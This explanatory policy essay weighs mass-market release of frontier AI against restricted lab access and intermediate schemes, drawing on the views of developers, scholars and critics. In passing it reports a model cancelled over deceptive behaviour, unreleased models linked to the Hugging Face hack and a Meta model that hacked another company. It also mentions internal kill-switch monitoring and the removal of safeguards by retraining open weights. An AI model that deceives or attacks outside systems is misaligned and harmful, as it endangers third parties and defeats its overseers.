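# Should powerful AI be a mass-market product? Commercial release, restricted laboratory access and the options between

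## Ways of giving people access to an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and largely decide who may use them. People who work on AI policy disagree about who should have access. Some would let anyone who pays use the strongest models, while others would keep them in research laboratories run by governments and universities. Intermediate schemes give users different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need a model for.

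Since late 2022, developers have usually released models to the mass market, offering them to anyone, free or for a fee, with no check beyond ordinary registration. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). But more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that staff are arguing over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and reserve them for the companies' own use. Some staff want the companies to stop training new ones.

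Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure the models they describe. The companies' public statements are consistent with the sources' claims, but milder. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI itself described a delay on 18 November, saying it needed the time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards.

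### From internal use to open weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the idea that the file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. The developer's ability to monitor use, change the model or withdraw access later depends mostly on where the file is stored.

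The most restrictive option is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The developer holds the only copy and owns or rents the machines, so it can log everything the model does, retrain it, or switch it off without breaking any customer's product. It still has to build the tools to do this. OpenAI has installed a system called Control Room, which Inc. Russia says tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

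A model used only inside a company can still affect people outside it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of mathematical results. The public received the results without access to the models. Some people in the field want this to be the general arrangement, with frontier models staying inside the companies and outsiders drawing on them through products for business, science or mathematics. Unreleased models can also cause harm outside the company, and Mills traces the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to such models.

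One step further out, the developer gives access to vetted users, meaning people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The restricted releases of 2026 were variants of this route. In 2019, OpenAI shared its early model GPT-2 with partner organisations and published a standard legal agreement for such arrangements. The developer has much more control if it gives a partner an account rather than a copy of the model. Little beyond a contract stops a partner with a copy from passing it on, whereas with an account the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can end the partner's access.

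Shevlane divides the controls on a hosted model into two kinds. Software-level controls are built into the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Procedural controls are rules about who may use the model. His example is a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could try to remove medicine from the training data, but this would be laborious and would also make the model worse for harmless uses. Alternatively, it could question applicants and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Vetting is attractive because it lets a developer leave a capability in place for people who have a good use for it.

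The developer of a mass-market service knows little about who its users are, but it still runs the model on its own servers. It can set rules for use, watch for violations, ban people who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Because it no longer selects its users, it relies on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. At the scale of ChatGPT, software has to do nearly all of the monitoring. A banned user may also return under another name, which would be harder if the developer had properly checked their identity.

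Charging for access does little to screen users by purpose. OpenAI now offers personal agents called dots, which act without waiting for a prompt, browse websites on their own remote computer and, with the user's permission, sign in to the user's accounts. OpenAI released them first on the more expensive Pro plan and some business plans, then on the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide in December 2026. Mediasat adds that dots can pay for purchases, for now only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and that the user has to confirm each payment. Access therefore varies by price and region within the mass market, but paying for the most expensive plan doesn't show what a subscriber wants to use it for.

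Many people also reach a model indirectly, through products that outside programmers have connected to it with an application programming interface (API). The developer hosts the model and sees the programmer's account and the requests sent through it, but the person typing may be someone else's customer. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API, it approved applications individually and required them to meet safety standards.

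Releasing a model's weights is the most open option. The developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can then copy, run and alter the model. The developer cannot see who runs it. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. A licence may forbid certain uses, as Meta's did for its Llama models in 2023, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find and sue. Users can also undo safeguards built into the model by retraining it to restore an ability the developer deliberately kept out. If the developer releases the training code and data too, others can rebuild the model without those safeguards.

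Shevlane thinks a developer can't publish just enough of a model to permit only the good uses, because people will either know too little to run it or enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built by researchers at Microsoft. They worried about its offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could find substitutes online, and those who did had a complete working model. In intermediate designs, the model runs on the user's own machine with protections against tampering, but Shevlane thinks controls work better when the model is hosted.

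Defenders of open release value this same freedom to alter a model. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in a 2024 essay that open release lets researchers examine models for bias and security flaws, and lets small organisations adapt them at a fraction of the cost of training their own. A hosted service, unlike open release, can provide these benefits only as far as the developer allows. But a developer cannot reverse the release of its weights, whereas it can withhold them now and publish them later if caution proves unnecessary.

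### Who uses a model and who supplies it

Arguments about "commercial" AI often confuse the question of who may use a model with the question of who owns and supplies it, which could be a company, a state, a university or some association of these. Someone who objects to selling a dangerous tool to strangers could be content with a company that sells only to hospitals, while someone who objects to private ownership of an important technology might want a public model that every citizen can use. The table sorts the options by both questions.

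| Supplier | Anyone may use the model | Only some people may use it |
|---|---|---|
| A company | ChatGPT, as a hosted service; GPT-2 from November 2019, as open weights | GPT-3 at its start, for approved users; unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models, for internal use |
| A public body or research consortium | BLOOM, with open code and documented training data | A state-owned model reserved for government and university researchers (a proposal) |

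In July 2022, the BigScience consortium, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. BLOOM shows that a model can come from outside the ordinary commercial system and be open to everyone. Chatham House rated it comparable to GPT-3, but GPT-3 was already two years old, so it is unclear whether such a group could match the frontier. Several of the public projects that Chatham House lists were also open, including a French initiative of July 2023 to create new models on open-source principles. In the United States, a 2023 bill proposed shared national infrastructure that would give a limited group, researchers and students, access to computing power, data and tools, but not to a finished frontier model.

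Companies restrict access for reasons that outsiders find hard to tell apart. Mistral, a French start-up that had published its earlier models, withheld the weights of Mistral Large in early 2024. Chatham House reports a suspicion that such moves protect market value as much as the public. Shevlane says that both commercial factors and fear of misuse contributed to OpenAI's decision to host GPT-3.

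A company could also own a model and run it on its own servers while a regulator or other outside body decides who gets access. Shevlane raises this possibility in response to the worry that hosting gives developers too much power. A model could therefore come under public control without moving to a public institution.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2019, it was not obvious that a leading model should be offered to everyone. On 14 February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications and releasing a much smaller version instead. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution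 and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

In May OpenAI recast the decision as a "staged release", in which it would publish successively larger versions, measured by number of parameters, a rough guide to capability. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the gaps between versions were meant to leave time for studying risks and benefits. In August OpenAI wrote that it intended to publish the largest version, but that misuse of the 774-million version or findings from a partner might change this.

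Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the full model, including code and weights, to 5 November, less than nine months after OpenAI had declined to release it. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so by then withholding GPT-2 could not have kept the general capability scarce. OpenAI released it partly to help people detect text written by GPT-2 and partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the caution prevented any harm.

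When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it did not publish the weights. Approved users reached the model through a web interface or the API. Google presented its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but decided not to release it widely. From August 2022, it let people who signed up try a few narrow demonstrations.

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022, open to people who registered, and reached a million users in five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The following month OpenAI published a statement, quoted by Chatham House, saying that its original thinking about openness had been wrong and that it now aimed to share access safely. By then the company was offering ChatGPT to almost anyone while keeping the weights of its leading models private.

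*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects OpenAI's later disclosures. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026. The company reported "more than 1.2 billion" again on 2 December, so any growth in between was too small to change the rounded figure. These are OpenAI's own counts, and it has not always used the same measure. In June it reported one billion monthly users.

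More than 100 million people now pay, including both consumer subscribers and business users. In February, OpenAI had reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million business users. Based on the December figures, roughly one user in twelve pays, so most people in the mass market for AI use it for free. Mediasat reports that Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, but did not separate consumers from businesses.

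## The case for selling powerful AI to everyone

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all argued for putting powerful AI in as many hands as possible, though they did not all mean the same product. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's goal as "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", by which he means mainly services that OpenAI runs. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). They compared it to rural electrification, which first brought electric light but produced larger gains through uses that people found later.

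Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants to give away some of the models themselves. On 10 August he published an essay on the subject, the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He warned against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI, and Meta would offer developers separate access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks. However, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025) reported that he wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as broadly as possible, but not necessarily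 every model.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that run much of the world's AI, has asked for both kinds of access. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called on Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos to "everyone" as a service, though the company had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Two days later, in his first post on X, he shared a letter in defence of open weights. Fortune (2026) says 25 companies had signed it.

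All three men have money at stake. OpenAI sells subscriptions, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman offers user access as the alternative to concentrated power and doesn't mention a market with many competing suppliers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central provider while presenting itself as a decentralising force. Meta uses its models in Facebook and Instagram, so it can profit from them without charging for the weights. Nvidia gains when more people run AI on its chips, and Huang also wants permission to sell the most advanced ones to China, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*. Zuckerberg also published his essay at an awkward time, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*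 (2026).

AI companies' commercial interests are a reason to check their arguments, but scholars who don't sell frontier models have made several of the same arguments, often more carefully.

### Learning by release

OpenAI's main argument is that releasing models makes later models safer. In what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases increasingly capable models, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this on a change in the company's view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, ordinary use of today's models teaches little about a later, dangerous one, and developers should practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld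 GPT-2.

OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the best way to learn what to expect from the next model is to observe the current one in real use. OpenAI adds that developers can't foresee every fault from theory or laboratory tests, and that society needs experience of each level of capability to adapt to it. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

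Altman now says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced and that it led OpenAI to this strategy. But GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and its harmlessness doesn't show how a much stronger model would behave.

A developer can learn from a release only if someone notices the harm while the developer can still act on it. Hosted services often meet this condition. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how people used a closed Microsoft image generator to make nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. Microsoft quickly fixed the tool, though the fix didn't affect pictures that people had already made and shared. No such fix is possible for offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open model, which people have also used to make many pictures of this kind.

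With a more dangerous capability, the first incident might be catastrophic. Altman himself says models might make it easier to create a new pathogen. If a developer discovered this ability only after selling the model, someone could already have used it to make a pathogen, and withdrawing the model would not stop the spread. Learning by release therefore suits faults that are common, visible and individually small, but it is much less suited to rare disasters, or to harms that build up so slowly that several newer models are on sale before anyone recognises them.

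The method also depends on capability increasing in small steps, because experience with one model would be a poorer guide to the next after a large jump. OpenAI considers the steady growth in usefulness so far an advantage for safety, but cautions that lessons from earlier models or training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Developers can learn a lot without a mass market. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI rightly presents this as a success for iterative deployment, but it learned those lessons without any public use of the model.

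Mass release adds a far wider range of users, including people who try to break the safeguards. It also gives schools, employers and legislators something concrete to respond to. The case for selling to everyone therefore depends more on society's need to adapt than on the developer's need to find bugs. Releasing weights can help society adapt, but it is a poor way to find bugs because the developer can no longer observe how the model is used.

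OpenAI's written doctrine allows it to keep some models off the market. If a model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits, the company might limit access to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Altman can imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. The reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this doctrine.

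### Wide adoption and national strength

Some advocates of broad access focus more on countries than on users. They draw on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technology changes the balance of economic power. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), Ding said that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

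*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the history behind this claim. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading basic chemical processes and machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, which under the usual theory should have made Japan the leading economy. But computers spread more widely and quickly through American businesses, and the United States kept its lead. Ding attributes these outcomes largely to training, arguing that countries adopt a technology well when they have many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

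*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, applied the idea to China. Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into those that measure invention and those that measure adoption. China's average rank for invention was 13.8, close to the US average of 11.9, but its average for adoption was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He also counted 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

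The argument for broad release builds on Ding's thesis, adding that AI is a general-purpose technology and that restricting access slows its adoption. The letter that Huang shared follows this reasoning. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Uses X Debut To Push Open-Weight AI Models* quotes its signatories, who want an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector" and consider this a better measure of American leadership than any single frontier model. It is unclear how far OpenAI shares this view of open weights. GamesBeat reported that OpenAI had not signed, but PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* lists it among the signatories, so it may have joined after the launch.

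Ding's history is good evidence that adoption matters, but it doesn't show that a country must sell its newest models without checks. He recommended that the United States support community colleges and set up applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. A government could do all this while requiring businesses to register before using the strongest models. Most firms could also begin with a slightly older model, if developers still offered one.

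Adoption is slow as well. Drezner objects that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity, so politicians following Ding's theory would have to plan much further ahead than they usually do. The same delay weakens the case against short restrictions. If a country needs twenty years to reorganise its economy around AI, keeping the best model from the public for six months would probably slow growth very little. A permanent restriction would be more serious, because firms discover uses for a model by experimenting with it. How much of the benefit depends on everyone having access is a separate empirical question.

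Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI. Ding concedes that forecasting is speculative, and two of his reviewers, Wei and Solingen, ask whether AI could replace workers quickly enough to drive its own spread. Adoption would then depend less on training people and might happen much faster than over decades.

Ding told the senators, in a caveat that advocates tend to leave out, that his analysis has less bearing on military power, where it can make sense to focus on who gets a breakthrough first. Mythos was restricted because of its hacking ability, which is arguably closer to military power than to electrification. Ding also rejected the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead, but his reassurance relied on his view in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind. That gap has since narrowed, and by July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had alarmed Americans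 with its Kimi model.

### Strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for wide access depends less on national competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They contrast two ways of handling its dangers. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open weights. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology.

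They prefer resilience partly because they expect nonproliferation to fail. The knowledge needed to train capable models is widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep restrictions working.

They also think restriction creates its own dangers. If most applications depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have deep enough access to study the models' safety. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked or stole the weights.

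Defences closer to the point of harm would still work in that case. Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment, which governments can control. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures are worthwhile no matter how the attacker got help.

They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about the risk of AI catastrophe, and they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability. They argue that the state should prefer measures that are useful no matter which side is right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

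They acknowledge that open release does not pass that test. It would help spread power if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that policymakers pursue it "cautiously" and prepare to change course. Their case for it is more guarded than Huang's or Zuckerberg's.

The two returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their main example is software that automatically searches programs for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders have benefited greatly, in part because they know their own systems better than attackers do. But the two acknowledge that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and they don't expect the transition to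 AI to be smooth by default. They also recognise that attackers can use a new model at once, without the slow reorganisation that delays businesses. Gradual economic change therefore does not guarantee time to prepare for misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is weakest on who would build the defences. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly protected, and the US government, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, is slowed by procedure and by the many people who can block a decision. Politicians are drawn to restriction because the executive can often impose it alone. If the government neglects defences, selling stronger models will expose these institutions sooner. Restriction would then give them extra time, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect only a few months, which would help a hospital only if it repaired its systems in that time.

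They accept that limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. So they are closer to supporters of temporary, selective access than the contrast between resilience and nonproliferation suggests. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how long a restriction can last and how much power a government needs to enforce it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their premise but is sympathetic to their policy of resilience. It argues that gradual effects at first do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, and that if AI is abnormal, slowing defenders while adversaries improve their attacks is especially dangerous. Someone can therefore favour resilience while expecting AI to be far more disruptive than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

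Huang made a rougher version of the argument to Axios. He said that outsiders can inspect open models and find their weaknesses, and that a world dependent on a single model would have "one single point of attack". He wants companies to harden powerful models through testing and rapid fixes instead of restricting them from the outset. He also said that withholding Mythos achieves little because open models are available anyway. But if open models are as good at hacking as Mythos, defenders lose little without it. If Mythos is better, withholding it denies attackers some capability, and anyone arguing for its release has to show, with evidence about actual misuse, that defenders would gain more from that extra capability than attackers would.

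### Equal access and equal power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, is most concerned about the power that exclusive access would give to those who have it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to proposals for safety standards and licences for frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help to cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service built on it.

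The developer's staff would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build better models, which would increase their advantage. Other powerful groups would spend whatever was necessary to train their own, or steal one. Howard thinks this could leave a few companies, governments and criminal organisations stronger than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience. A licensing board would make things worse, because it would decide who could build the technology, and the companies it was meant to regulate would want to control it.

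His alternative draws on the Enlightenment, when societies began to extend education and the vote beyond a small elite. He would support open models, regulate harmful uses, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Since most people are not malicious, he expects a public with full access to do more to find and counter threats than a handful of company employees could.

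Howard names ChatGPT as an example of the narrow service that leaves the public at a disadvantage, so his argument does not support it, and even OpenAI's paying customers are among his "have-nots". By his reasoning, Altman's plan to give everyone a personal AGI would spread useful tools, but OpenAI would keep the model itself, which is more powerful. A subscription still narrows the gap between the public and the company's staff compared with no access, but the company can change or withdraw the service.

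Open weights would not make people equal either. Howard estimated that training GPT-4 cost around $100 million, and described how Google benefits from its data and its own chips and data centres. Google would keep these advantages even if every developer published its weights. Someone with a laptop can download the same file as someone with a data centre, but the person with the data centre can run thousands of copies for longer and afford to train a successor.

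Zuckerberg has used this inequality to argue for openness. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. His reasons for supporting open weights are hard to combine with Howard's, because Howard hopes that openness will prevent a few groups from dominating everyone else, while Zuckerberg's account of safety relies on large institutions keeping their advantage. Altman also recognises that access is not enough. He wants people to have "a lot of compute power" along with easy-to-use AI, and thinks governments may have to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the gains.

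The well-meaning majority that Howard relies on offers more protection against some threats than others. Many defenders can share a software fix, but having mostly harmless users helps less if one person can start an epidemic. He proposes securing the physical means of doing harm, such as machines that print DNA. He admits this would be a big job, though a smaller one than policing every computer.

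The 2026 hack of Hugging Face contradicts another of Howard's premises, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does harm only when someone uses it. The unreleased models behind the hack harmed an outside company. Regulators therefore have a reason to inspect what developers do internally, which Howard's focus on public uses leaves out, but the hack gives them no reason to trust a small group with sole access. His list of dangerous "haves" includes governments as well as companies, so his objection also applies to a state that reserves the best models for its own laboratories.

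## The case for keeping powerful AI in government and university laboratories

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. He would have liked more results like this before AI became a consumer product. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more things like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). DeepMind belongs to Google, so he may have meant a company's lab.

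In 2026 Hassabis described his ideal to the interviewer Cleo Abram, in a conversation transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. The best scientists would have worked together on general AI in "a kind of CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly. He thought this route might have taken ten or twenty years longer. In the meantime, researchers would have built single-purpose systems, and the public would have had the medicines, materials and energy sources that came out of them.

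Hassabis told Abram that this didn't happen because language turned out to be much easier for AI than he and his colleagues had expected, and because ChatGPT's success started a commercial race. But he also said the race had sped up progress and let anyone use models perhaps three to six months behind the ones inside the companies. He accepts much of OpenAI's case for learning by release too, so he seems to regard early release as a trade-off rather than simply a mistake.

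Hassabis's current proposals would leave frontier models on the market. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July 2026, he wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and proposed an American standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded largely by the industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that passing the review could later become a condition of deployment in the United States, and that the country's national laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough,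 according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August and is now chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind. He has not since called for withdrawing AI products. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes him as saying in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He now expects AGI in two to three years, so a careful joint project that needed an extra decade would finish long after its competitors unless someone made them stop.

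### Competition, ownership and science

Supporters of restriction start from commercial pressure. A developer that tests a model for another six months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and buyers can't easily see how thoroughly either company tested. A laboratory with a fixed budget and nothing to sell could take the extra time. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a podcast in which Hassabis said that the race between companies and countries makes scientific rigour hard to maintain. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, writes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the companies most worried about AI keep going because they are also afraid of losing the frontier to someone less careful.

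However, governments also race, and Hassabis told Abram that rivalry between the United States and China adds to the commercial pressure. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks governments privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project had no customers, yet the United States dropped the project's uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a full explosion. Taking AI away from companies would therefore allow more time for testing only if the government in charge felt able to wait.

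Other supporters object to private ownership itself, however carefully a company tests. Daalder points out that no country lets a company own or sell nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared the most powerful AI to nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and if he is right, Daalder sees no reason to leave it with his company. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Ackerman, an American national security journalist, cites a draft bill supported by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm, which is an uncharitable reading of a rule about when to block a release. His stronger point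 is that outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way of advertising how powerful their products are.

Public ownership is one remedy for that, and compulsory inspection is another. Daalder's examples support both. States keep nuclear weapons for themselves, but private companies may sell medicines and civilian nuclear power once a public authority has approved them. Whether frontier models should be treated like nuclear weapons or like the other two depends on whether a regulator can make a general model safe enough to sell, or whether every copy will have the dangerous capability.

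The scientific argument for restricting access is that the public can have an AI system's discoveries without having the system itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is an example. In a 2021 meeting, Demis Hassabis's team was planning the usual service, in which biologists would submit a protein and wait for its predicted structure. Hassabis worked out that the system needed about ten seconds per protein and that science knew of about 200 million proteins, which comes to about a year of work for 63 machines. DeepMind instead predicted all the structures in advance and put them in a free public database. Hassabis told a Stanford audience, in the conversation published by McDowell (2026), that no single organisation could have done all the research that the database made possible.

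AlphaFold is an unusually favourable case because it can answer only a finite list of questions, so a laboratory can answer them all in advance, which is impossible with a general model. A laboratory that kept a general model to itself would have to choose which problems to work on, perhaps as observatories do when astronomers apply for telescope time, and people whose problems weren't chosen would get nothing. DeepMind also published AlphaFold's code in 2021, so biologists had the tool as well as its results. This carried little risk because AlphaFold does only one thing. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for developing narrow systems than for keeping general ones in laboratories.

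### Five designs

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island" for AI research in his April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Researchers trying to build AI far beyond human ability would work in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Governments would ban all other attempts, and companies could sell what the facility produced only once it was provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of research.

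Many people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a well-funded public research centre that would work alongside companies. Such a centre could give universities powerful models, but it would not stop companies from building or selling their own unless governments added a ban. Likewise, CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, and any country that can afford an accelerator may build one.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, pay for the consortium together and share the benefits. Companies could continue to develop narrow AI. They left open how to persuade governments to agree to this plan and what laws would enforce it.

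Nationalising the existing AI companies would not necessarily change who uses their models. A state-owned OpenAI could go on offering ChatGPT to everyone, or reserve its models for the army. Daalder suggested a variant in which the European Union would buy Anthropic, as an alternative to the company selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold those shares in November 2026, so a buyer would now have to persuade its shareholders as well as its managers.

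Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, divides AI systems by type rather than by user. He considers three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He would allow systems that are strong in one or two, which he calls tools. AlphaFold, for instance, is highly competent but narrow. He wants nobody to build a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three, because it could replace people entirely and he thinks they could not control it.

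| Design | Who builds the strongest systems | Who uses them | What companies may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | Researchers in one secure facility | The same researchers | Systems proved safe on the island |
| CERN for AI, as Hassabis imagined it | Leading scientists working together | The same scientists | Narrow systems and the discoveries made with them |
| MAGIC | A consortium of states | The consortium, which shares the benefits among its members | Narrow AI |
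| Nationalisation | The existing companies, under state ownership | Whoever the state chooses | Whatever the state allows |
| Aguirre's line | Nobody, for now, if a system combines all three properties | Nobody, though people may use tools | Tools, under rules that become stricter with risk |

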